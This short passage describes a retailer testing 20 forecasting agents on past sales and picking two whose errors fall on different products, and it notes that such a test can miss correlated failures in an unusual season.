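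When the retailer tests the 20 agents on its past sales, it can compare their errors on each product as well as their overall accuracy. It could then hire two good forecasters that tend to be wrong about different products. But the test would miss a flaw that appears only in an unusual season, when both could still be wrong together.
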